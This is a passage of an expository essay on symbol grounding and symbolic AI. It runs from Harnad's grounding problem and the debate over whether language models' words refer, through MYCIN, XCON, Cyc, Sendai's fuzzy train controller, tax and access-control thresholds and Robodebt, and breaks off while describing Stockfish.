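Whether most things appear to stay the same after an action can depend on the choice of vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing the "fridgeon". Any particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on. Turning off the refrigerator changes a property of every particle, so the rule that most things stay the same looks false. Logic can describe fridgeons and gives no reason to leave them out, so a programmer who omits them without a second thought is using knowledge that none of the rules contain.

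## Whether a program's symbols can mean anything without perception

A programmer who leaves fridgeons out of a program knows what a refrigerator is, and so does anyone who reads the program's rules. The program has only the symbol "refrigerator", and it would reach the same conclusions if the programmer had typed "X17" instead. Some critics of symbolic AI argue that a system that handles only symbols cannot mean anything by them, and they think this is a more basic fault than any trouble with vague concepts.

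### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist then at Princeton, named this objection in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). *Symbol grounding* is the connection to things in the world that gives a system's symbols their meaning without an outside interpreter. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each unknown word leads to other unknown words, and the learner never reaches one they understand.

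Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages, but they could use their own language, their experience of the world and guesses about what ancient people were likely to write. A person learning Chinese as a first language would have none of these. Harnad thought the task was then impossible, and added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

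He argued that a purely symbolic program is in the same position. Its rules combine and change symbols according to their shape alone. People can interpret the symbols, but the rules make no use of the interpretation. Suppose a program contains two rules:

- Something is X17 if it is both X4 and X9, and not otherwise.
- Nothing is both X4 and X5.

The program can infer that nothing is both X17 and X5. Its rules are true if X17 means "zebra", X4 "horse", X9 "striped" and X5 "cow", but they are just as true if X17 means "iced tea", X4 "tea", X9 "iced" and X5 "coffee". Nothing in the program determines which reading is correct, and although further rules would exclude some readings, those rules would also consist of symbols that somebody has to interpret.

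Harnad presented his problem as a version of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room and receiving messages in Chinese. He follows rules for choosing which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers cannot tell his replies from a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, yet he understands none of the conversation. He concluded that the computer would not understand it either.

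Searle's and Harnad's arguments have different targets, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains. Searle's argument was about understanding, and he meant it to apply to neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad asked only how symbols could be about things, whether or not the system understands them. He raised this problem for symbolic AI and thought it could be solved.

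Harnad also said that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the human mind and not for AI in general. If a program with ungrounded symbols performs as well as an AI researcher wants, the researcher has no reason to ground them. A payroll program, for example, can calculate wages correctly even though only its users connect its symbols to money and work. But Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

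### Exact symbols without grounding, and vague words with it

A symbol can have an exact definition and no grounding, and a grounded word can be vague:

| | Connected to the world | Connected only to other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Above 30 °C" in a device with a thermometer | "Child" defined as "person under eighteen" in a tax program |
| Vague | "Warm" in a robot that learned the word from room temperatures and people's comments on them | "70 grains make a heap", stored as half true in a program that never encounters sand |

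The methods in the previous section therefore don't help ground a program's symbols. If a program stores 0.5 instead of "true", the 0.5 is another symbol that somebody has to interpret. Perception doesn't remove vagueness either, since the people in Labov's experiment could see the drawings clearly and still disagreed about which ones were cups.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad did not want to get rid of symbols. He proposed a system with three kinds of representation, built from the senses upwards.

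The first are *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. A system can compare these copies to judge how alike two animals look. It cannot tell from the copies alone which animals are horses, because there are too many copies and they blend into one another.

*Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably separate a horse from anything it might be confused with, such as a mule or a donkey. The system attaches a name to each category. At this stage "horse" is just a response the system gives when a horse is in view, and it can't yet be part of a statement.

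*Symbolic representations* combine the names. If a system can recognise horses and stripes, the rule "zebra = horse & stripes" gives it a grounded symbol for an animal it has never seen, so in principle it could identify the first zebra it came across. Harnad thought a language could grow in this way from a basic stock of grounded names, using a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

Harnad suggested a neural network for the middle stage. The network receives the sensory copies along with feedback about the right names, and it adjusts its connections until it can name the objects. His answer to the grounding problem was a hybrid of a symbolic system and a neural network. In his view, a purely symbolic model does not connect its symbols to objects, and a pure network makes that connection but cannot combine its names into statements.

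The features that the network finds can be revised. In an example Harnad borrowed from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people might first apply "gold" to any shiny yellow metal, then discover that fool's gold is shiny and yellow too and look for better features. "Gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out.

The proposal appears to conflict with the evidence on family resemblance, since Rosch and Mervis found almost no attributes that all members of a category shared. Harnad replied that nobody had looked for the shared features properly. He argued that these features are in the sensory signal, so asking people to list attributes will not reveal them. He said purely sensory categories must have such features, because otherwise people could not identify the members as successfully as they do.

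That reasoning is weak for borderline cases, which people do not identify consistently. But the hybrid can work without perfectly reliable features. A network that gives a vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl a score of 0.5 for "bowl" still connects the word to the vessel in front of its camera.

### Connecting a program to the world

Defenders of symbolic AI, including Jerry Fodor, had already answered the dictionary argument by saying that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad did not deny this, but he thought it made the problem sound trivial. Many symbolists imagined that they could build the reasoning part first and plug in cameras later, but working out which things in an image are horses is a large part of what intelligence has to do.

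*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) describes how a robot's sensors, and possibly its moving parts, can causally link its internal symbols to external reality. But according to Müller's *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that the whole system would still not understand Chinese if someone added cameras and microphones. To the person in the room, the camera's output would be just more meaningless marks.

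Coelho Mollo and Millière have a related objection that does not depend on understanding. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog inside the system only connects two representations, and something still has to make the image about dogs. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its words would be tied to sights, sounds and movements as closely as possible, but the network would never have interacted with anything itself.

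Causal links are also too common to be enough for meaning. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but smoke doesn't represent anything unless some system uses that information. A causal link doesn't explain mistakes either. Suppose a robot applies "horse" to horses and to donkeys in fog. If "horse" meant whatever causes the robot to use it, the word would mean "horse or donkey in fog", and the robot could never misapply it.

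Many philosophers account for mistakes by appealing to the history of the link between a symbol and what it represents. Certain neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge. On this approach, the robot's "horse" detector can be wrong about a donkey because training shaped it to respond to horses.

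Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, doubts that computation could ever achieve grounding. If a mind computes with symbols that already have meaning, that meaning still has to be explained. If the symbols have no meaning, the mind has no thoughts about anything, and Müller argues that it needs such thoughts to give the symbols meaning. He concludes that a purely computational mind would have to start out with meaningful symbols. The second half of this argument is open to question, because in Harnad's hybrid, feedback links "horse" to horses without the system first having to think about horses.

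In 2008 the roboticist Luc Steels published a paper called *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* He based this claim on experiments in which robots played guessing games about objects they could see. One robot chose an object, found a category that distinguished it from the others, such as a range of colours, and produced a word for that category. Another robot guessed which object the first had chosen and found out whether the guess was right. Both then adjusted their words and categories, and over many games the robots developed a shared vocabulary that no programmer had written.

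These robots meet Harnad's challenge on a small scale, because what a word picks out depends on the robots' own perception and their success in the game, not on a human reader's interpretation. But researchers designed the game and decided what counted as success, and words for visible objects are very different from words like "fair". *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) reports that Steels named the construction of autonomous networks of meaning as a new challenge.

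### Meaning from inferences

Another reply holds that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. The best example is "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", fully understands the word. "And" doesn't refer to an object that could be perceived, so a symbol in a program without sensors can have the word's full meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical words and perhaps for others such as "but" and "therefore".

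The reply is less convincing for "horse". The rules about zebras also fit iced tea, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out more generally that indefinitely many webs of statements are consistent. Something outside these webs has to determine which one describes the actual world.

A program may need only a little perception for its symbols to have definite meanings. Suppose it stores six colour words and a list of which colours are neighbours: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple and back to red. If "red" meant orange, "orange" meant yellow and so on around the circle, every statement about neighbours would still be true. Twelve assignments of colours to words fit the list. Showing the program a red object labelled "red" leaves two of them, and then showing it an orange object labelled "orange" leaves one. The other four words now have definite meanings, although nobody has shown the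 program anything yellow, green, blue or purple.

### Symbols as agreements

Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* that a symbol always means something *to someone*. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished symbols, which depend entirely on agreement, from signs that resemble what they stand for and signs that are physically connected to it. Nothing about a flag's cotton and ink, for example, makes it stand for one country rather than another. Equipping a program with the machinery of symbolic AI therefore does not make it a user of symbols.

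Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind proposed judging machines by how well they take part in such agreements. A skilled user of symbols can learn existing conventions, invent new ones, change the meaning of old ones and explain the reasoning behind them, and each of these abilities is a matter of degree. They found that language models could correctly use an invented verb after reading its definition. The models also had some success at finding what unites apparently unrelated things, such as particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, which all involve strings. But the models did not deliberately change a word's meaning to improve a definition. These findings are about models from 2021 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

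Santoro and colleagues recommended immersing learning systems in human social life. They cited a project in which agents learned from more than 600,000 recorded episodes of people interacting in a virtual playroom. One player gave another a task, such as "pick up the blue duck and bring it to the bedroom".

Agreement explains why English speakers use "horse" for horses and not for cows, but not how they pick out horses, which they have to do before they can agree on a name. A machine that joins in the agreement also needs some access to the things being named. The playroom agents had this access because they could see the duck.

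### From symbols to vectors

Harnad thought that networks avoided the grounding problem as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems, but he was considering networks that receive sensory input. A language model trained only on text is much closer to his learner with the whole of Chinese literature. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Replacing symbols with numbers does not seem to connect words any better to the things they refer to, a difficulty that Coelho Mollo and Millière call the *vector grounding problem*.

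Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on different islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus listens in until it has learned the statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers both people. It has never seen a coconut and does not know that the signals are about anything. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the octopus probably would too. It would still be unclear whether its messages were about coconuts.

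Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", for which they distinguish five uses:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | The word and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
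| Communicative | Two speakers' use of a word | Checking that both mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A word and stored knowledge | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect representations to other representations. Access to a database therefore "grounds" a language model in a sense that does not solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

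*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that language models can achieve referential grounding. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for it. A system's internal states must carry information about the world through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

On the first condition, they point out that the people who wrote a language model's training text had seen coconuts, so the model is connected to coconuts through those people. Similarly, most people can talk and think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it.

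The second condition is harder to meet, because a network that learns to predict the next word is judged by how well it predicts text. Developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by criteria that typically include truthfulness, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot to give answers that would rank highly. This training is more likely to preserve internal states that help the chatbot produce true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the chatbot can then be wrong about the world as well as about the next word, even without a camera or a body.

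Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything. Their standard for grounding may still be too low. A reader who commented on their later blog post about the paper asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, an automatic regulator that can hold an oven at a set temperature. People also select the controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour. If the controller meets the standard, grounding is real but very easy to achieve.

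### Borrowed meanings

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take the opposite view. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult written material and interpret it, or ask a language model and interpret its output. People also have direct experience of the world, which has no equivalent in the language model's route.

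Floridi and colleagues call an answer sound if everything in it is among the claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable material. Suppose the material supports claims A, B and C. A model that answers "A and B" is sound, and one that adds D is hallucinating, even if D is true. If the material is wrong about B, the answer "A and B" is still sound but partly false. Soundness therefore depends on how the model's answers relate to human knowledge, and the model has no independent access to the facts. They conclude that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

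Both sides agree that a text-only model is connected to the world through people, but they disagree about whether that indirect connection belongs to the model. The comparison with uranium only partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, because someone who has never seen uranium has seen other metals. In Harnad's terms, that person builds "uranium" from grounded words, as Harnad built "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", but a text-only model has no words grounded in its own perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call the model's complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case.

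Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023; published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) objects to the second condition. The theory behind that condition was developed for animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the flies themselves determine which detectors survive. The people who rate a chatbot's answers, however, are judging text, and Cojocariu argues that the model relies on their connection to the world. But when a rater checks an answer against the facts, the facts do affect the training. The objection therefore shows that the model's connection to the world is indirect and only as reliable as the raters' checking.

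Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, defends the middle position that a language model's words can refer to things, but only derivatively. He builds on other philosophers' view that what a word refers to depends on its history. People today can refer to Napoleon because an unbroken chain of speakers connects them to people who knew him, and a language model's use of the name may belong to the same chain. Rhee objects that a chain does not explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. For that, the model needs a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that lets speakers settle on the same thing. Human profiles also include memories and perceptions, and they leave traces in language. Training can turn those traces into numerical relations inside a model, which gives it the form of reference that Rhee calls derivative.

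### What models learn about the world from text

Experiments can show how much of the world's structure a model learns from text, but not whether a borrowed meaning is the model's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière review several such experiments. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues tried to infer the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the internal representations of language models. They did better than chance with every model, and better with larger models.

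In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave models a few colour names with their RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 performed well. A few fixed points were enough to place the rest, much as the colour circle would suggest. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in small grids made of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids, so it was not just repeating the usual layout. However, an RGB code is a string of numbers, so the test connected colour words to other symbols and did not require the model to recognise a colour.

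Two studies from 2023 bear more directly on perception because they connect language models to vision models. Li and colleagues compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a simple linear mapping could translate between their internal spaces. These spaces were more similar in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model could often caption pictures accurately when a similar mapping fed it the output of a vision model.

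Similar structure does not amount to meaning, since anyone can find some mapping between two large enough sets of things. But these results suggest that Harnad's comparison with a dictionary was too pessimistic. Text contains so much of the world's structure that a fairly simple link to images can supply much of what is missing. Text doesn't contain everything, though, and the study of Llama 3 described earlier found that the model's representations were weaker on features that people judge by sight.

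### An object called a kluben

Oka tried to test symbol grounding by questioning models directly. The prompt introduced an unknown object called a "kluben", which is "warm, soft, but elastic and absorbs light". It asked for ideas for a story about klubens, the inner traits a kluben with emotions would have, and an explanation of how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. The test was zero-shot, so the prompt included no examples of good answers. Thirteen models or model versions answered five times each, and each answer could score up to 60 points.

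OpenAI's o3 averaged 56.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash 54.2 and GPT-4o 53.4. Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, scored 0 every time. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to give meaningful and stable responses to the grounding problem.

The scores don't support a conclusion about grounding. GPT-4o was the only grader, and it also graded its own answers, though Oka hid the models' names. There were no human answers for comparison. The criteria included creativity and style. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with only about 3 billion connection strengths, beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 50.2 to 48.4.

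The test also has a more basic problem that better grading would not fix. The kluben exists only as a description, so models only have to connect words with other words. Cojocariu argues that no test that uses only language can distinguish grounding from great skill with language. A better test, based on Harnad's zebra example, would describe an unfamiliar object in words, then show the model several real objects and ask it to pick out the right one.

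### Models trained on images and robot action

Models that learn from both images and text can take a test like that. In one common method, a network receives a picture and a caption and learns to predict whether they belong together. It ends up giving similar vectors to pictures of horses and sentences about horses, which is close to the role Harnad gave neural networks in his hybrid. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that image input alone is not enough, because a model may learn patterns among pixels without any of its states acquiring the function of representing horses.

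In their blog post, they find robot models more interesting. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of movements. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that succeed. A robot's success at picking up a cup depends on what happens to the cup, so no one has to rate a description of it. This answers Cojocariu's complaint about human raters better than any chatbot can. But the argument rests on how the models learn, and no experiment has shown that their words have meaning in a sense that would satisfy Searle.

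The grounding objection therefore applies to any system that works only with text or symbols, whether it uses rules or a neural network. If meaning borrowed from people who have perceived things is enough for language models, it should also be enough for many rule-based programs. Their programmers learned the word "horse" from people who had seen horses, and they correct the rules when a program gives false answers.

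Neural networks do have a practical advantage, because training has been far more successful than hand-written rules at recognising objects in images. That is a reason to use them for perception, but not necessarily for the reasoning that follows. If a vision network detects a cup on a table, a rule-based program can take the symbols "cup" and "table" from its output, and those symbols are then as closely connected to the cup and the table as the network's own outputs are.

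## Rule-based systems in use

Most rule-based programs in practical use have relied on a person, rather than a vision network, to supply their symbols. Someone examines the patient or reads the order form and types in what they find, and the program applies its rules to those entries. The best-documented examples are expert systems from the 1970s and 1980s.

### MYCIN and its certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Shortliffe (1976) gives a typical rule in *Details of the Consultation System*: if nobody has identified the organism for certain, and it is rod-shaped, grows in air and is "gram-negative" in a standard staining test, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and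 almost 500 by 1978.

The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). As MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the doctors who supplied the rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", which a strict "if A then B" could not express. So the developers attached a strength to each rule and wrote formulas for combining them. Here is an example with invented evidence:

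| Step | Calculation | Certainty that the organism is in the family |
|---|---|---|
| The rule above applies, but the user is only 0.7 sure of the shape and certain of the rest | 0.7 (the weakest condition) × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| A second rule supports the conclusion with 0.5 | 0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) | 0.78 |
| A third rule counts against it with −0.4 | (0.78 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) | 0.63 |

MYCIN ignored any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less. This cut-off caused trouble in an early version, which subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might give 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would reduce the total to 0.199, and MYCIN would drop the conclusion. The division in the last row of the table fixed this. With the same evidence, the newer formula gives about 0.99.

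Other faults remained. Ten rules of strength 0.3 combine to give 0.97, even if they all reflect the same underlying fact. The result also depends on how the programmer divides up the rules. Suppose any of three symptoms supports a diagnosis with strength 0.5, and a patient has all three. In classical logic, one rule that joins the symptoms with "or" is equivalent to three separate rules, but here the single rule gives 0.5 and the separate rules give 0.875.

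The numbers also combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it was. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so that MYCIN would not miss it.

In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every rule's strength rounded to a coarser scale. With only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 available, MYCIN recommended the same drugs in nine of the ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, it did so in seven, although its list of suspected organisms changed in nine. The task didn't require an exact strength for "suggests", partly because one drug often works against many organisms, so the advice could stay the same when the diagnosis changed.

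MYCIN dealt differently with vague words in its questions. When it asked whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", the doctor could answer yes, no or something like "Yes (0.7)". MYCIN could then reason from that answer, although it could not judge for itself whether a dose was adequate. If the doctor typed a question mark, MYCIN printed any explanation that the rule's author had provided. The developers considered using fuzzy logic to compare the doctor's idea of "adequate" with the author's, but decided that it would add needless detail.

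### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these recommendations and the treatment each patient had actually received. They did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a program.

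| Prescriber | Judgements of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% (average 55.5%) | 3–5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

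MYCIN and the patients' own doctors both missed nothing, but MYCIN was more selective. The doctors often avoided misses by prescribing several broad antibiotics when one or none would have been enough.

The study supports the claim that MYCIN performed at about the level of specialists. It does not show that MYCIN was better than the best of them, because MYCIN received 52 favourable judgements out of 80 and the top specialist received 50. Not all of MYCIN's 28 unfavourable judgements reflected errors. In one case it prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second antibiotic and rejected its advice. A program of explicit rules therefore scored well by the judges' standards even though they shared no exact boundary for "acceptable treatment".

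MYCIN did well on written cases but never entered routine clinical use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. But MYCIN's certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

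### XCON and the cost of change

XCON, first called R1, went into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation. The company let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were one of a kind. Staff had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together and fit in the cabinets. The company had tried several times to automate this job with conventional programs and failed.

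In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes building the rule-based version at Carnegie Mellon University. One rule applies, roughly, when the program is placing circuit boards, the next board connects terminals to the computer, and a suitable rack has enough free slots. The program then checks whether there is also enough panel space for the board. The terms in this rule have exact meanings because engineers designed the parts to fit together, and anyone can count the slots.

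Even so, nobody could write all the rules in advance. The first version had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. Experts could usually state the missing rules only after seeing the program make a mistake. They mistakenly swore that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the task.

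In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, most of them in details that human configurers did not even work out. The company expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of roughly equal size:

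- a wrong description of a component
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as someone had typed it in
- a complaint about a configuration that was in fact correct

If these proportions also held for the orders, XCON's rules and data were at fault in about 24% of them. None of the five groups consists of borderline cases. Most of the recorded problems had ordinary causes, although McDermott was not looking for vagueness, and a disagreement between experts could have been recorded under "wrong rule".

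One complaint about XCON concerned incomplete orders. About a fifth of orders lacked necessary parts, and XCON added them, as its designers had intended. But the factories wanted to assemble whatever they could while they asked the customer about the missing parts. What counted as a useful configuration depended on its purpose, and XCON's rules covered only one purpose. About 50 more rules solved the problem by having XCON configure incomplete orders a second time, leaving out any parts that depended on the missing ones.

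XCON improved with use. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it saved the company $25 million a year. But it also kept growing:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The last two figures come from Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, and from Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over XCON. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but about half of its rules, around 3,100, changed every year, and Soloway and colleagues reported that it was becoming harder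 to change. Digital responded by developing a new rule language for XCON's successor.

Much of this cost came from changes to the products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Their program, PROSE, also used explicit symbols, but it stored the product descriptions in one place and automatically flagged contradictions between them. Preparing a specification by hand had usually taken 7 to 14 days, while PROSE could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button. Because a certain shelf has seven slots, one rule limits the number of circuit packs of one type to seven minus the number of another. Other rules enforced restrictions that the marketing department had chosen. In both cases, the company could decide what counted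 as a valid product and write that into the program.

A neural network would also have needed new information whenever the products changed. XCON's upkeep therefore shows that hand-written knowledge is expensive to maintain in a changing field, but it doesn't show how much cheaper a learning system would have been.

### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems are *brittle*, meaning they can work well within their subject but fail absurdly just outside it. Douglas Lenat's favourite example was a medical program that diagnoses measles when asked about a rusty car. Lenat thought such programs lacked the common sense that people never bother to write down, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to record it.

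Cyc's staff used a language based on formal logic to enter statements, for example that people who have died stay dead. Most of the statements are defaults that allow exceptions. Cyc also divides its knowledge into contexts, so it can record that Dracula is a vampire in fiction and that vampires do not exist in the real world. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work.

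Cyc far exceeded Minsky's guess of a million facts without coming close to general intelligence, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. It did find some commercial and medical uses. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used it to help researchers find the records of suitable patients by asking questions in English.

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, has called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed endless data entry and could not improve by itself. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a critic of purely neural AI, Lenat argued that Cyc could give step-by-step reasons for its conclusions in a way that language models could not reliably match. Outsiders have had little evidence for judging Cyc, because its owners kept most of the system private and published few results on tests also used for other programs.

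Cyc is the strongest field evidence that writing common-sense knowledge by hand does not lead to general intelligence at a practical cost, but it is weaker evidence about why. Cyc could represent exceptions and contexts, but its knowledge may have been incomplete, its reasoning too slow, or English too hard to translate into logic. Nobody has separated these possible causes from one another or from vagueness, and the project's record alone is not enough to do so.

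### A train that stops "accurately"

In 1987 the Japanese city of Sendai opened a subway line with trains driven by a fuzzy controller from Hitachi. Its rules used words that a driver might use, such as "good" to describe a stop. The controller predicted the results of several power and brake settings and graded each predicted result for comfort, accuracy and other aims.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how such rules lead to a definite action. Suppose the degree to which a stop is "accurate" falls evenly from 1 at the platform mark to 0 at 50 cm away. If the train keeps its present braking, it will stop 20 cm past the mark, which is 0.6 accurate, and the ride will be 0.9 comfortable. If it brakes harder, it will stop 5 cm from the mark, which is 0.9 accurate, but the ride will be only 0.5 comfortable. When a rule requires a stop to be both accurate *and* comfortable, each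 option's score is the lower of its two numbers. The present braking scores 0.6 and harder braking scores 0.5, so the train keeps its present braking.

Neither word has a natural boundary, but the engineers only had to choose curves that worked. Passengers do not care exactly where "accurate" begins, and the controller repeats its calculation throughout the stop, so it can correct small errors. The task also suits rules because instruments measure speed and distance directly. Sendai shows that explicit rules containing vague words can control trains on a working railway. It does not show that fuzzy logic was necessary, because conventional equations could also have controlled them.

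### Thresholds and referrals

Present-day software for tax and access control handles vague words mainly by using a fixed threshold or by leaving the hard cases to people.

British tax law uses an exact rule in some cases and leaves others partly to human judgment. Whether someone "lives in" the United Kingdom can be unclear, but anyone who spends at least 183 days there in a tax year counts as resident, so a program only has to count the days. People who spend fewer days there may face further tests, one of which depends on whether they have a "home" in the country. The law only partly defines "home", so someone may have to judge whether a flat that a person uses on and off is one.

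The British tax authority, HMRC, also offers an online tool that checks whether a worker counts as employed or self-employed for tax. The courts have never reduced this distinction to a definition. The tool asks a fixed series of questions, such as whether the worker may send a substitute, who decides how the work is done and who bears the financial risk. It answers "employed", "self-employed" or "unable to determine". A sizeable minority of users get the third answer and can then ask HMRC's staff.

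Tax advisers often complain that the tool gives too little weight to whether each side is obliged to offer and accept work. If they are right, the tool is missing a factor, which is a different fault from having to draw a line through borderline cases.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, sets a threshold for what counts as "public". Its customers write policies stating who may read their files, and an automated checker translates the policies into logic. The checker can prove whether any request from an outsider would get through, without trying requests one at a time. Amazon reported in 2022 that it was running a billion such checks a day.

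Under Amazon's storage rules, a file-access policy that admits a block of up to 16,777,216 ordinary internet addresses can count as non-public, while one that admits a block twice that size counts as public. Nobody thinks the English word "public" has its boundary there, but the number works because Amazon needs a consistent warning and has the authority to choose when customers get one.

These systems succeed because a legislature or a company can define a word for everyone who uses the program, which nobody can do for "fair" in ordinary conversation.

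A precise rule can also give wrong results. From the mid-2010s, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt compared people's benefit payments with their yearly income from tax records. When it lacked details of their fortnightly earnings, it assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, would be treated as having earned $1,000 a fortnight all year. The scheme would conclude that they had been overpaid. "Average fortnightly income" is a clear concept, but the scheme used it in place of what people had actually earned. In 2019 the government conceded that raising debts this way was unlawful.

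### Stockfish

Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs, combines explicit search with a neural network. The rules of chess are exact, so a program can list every legal move, every reply, and so on. It cannot follow most games to the end, so it stops at some point and judges the position. To save time, it abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined.

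Judging a chess position involves vague concepts, such as a "safe" king or a "weak" pawn. For years Stockfish used a hand-written formula that gave points for such features and added them up, much like the chair formula in the first section. Its developers adjusted the points by having different versions play large numbers of games against one another. With this formula, Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player.

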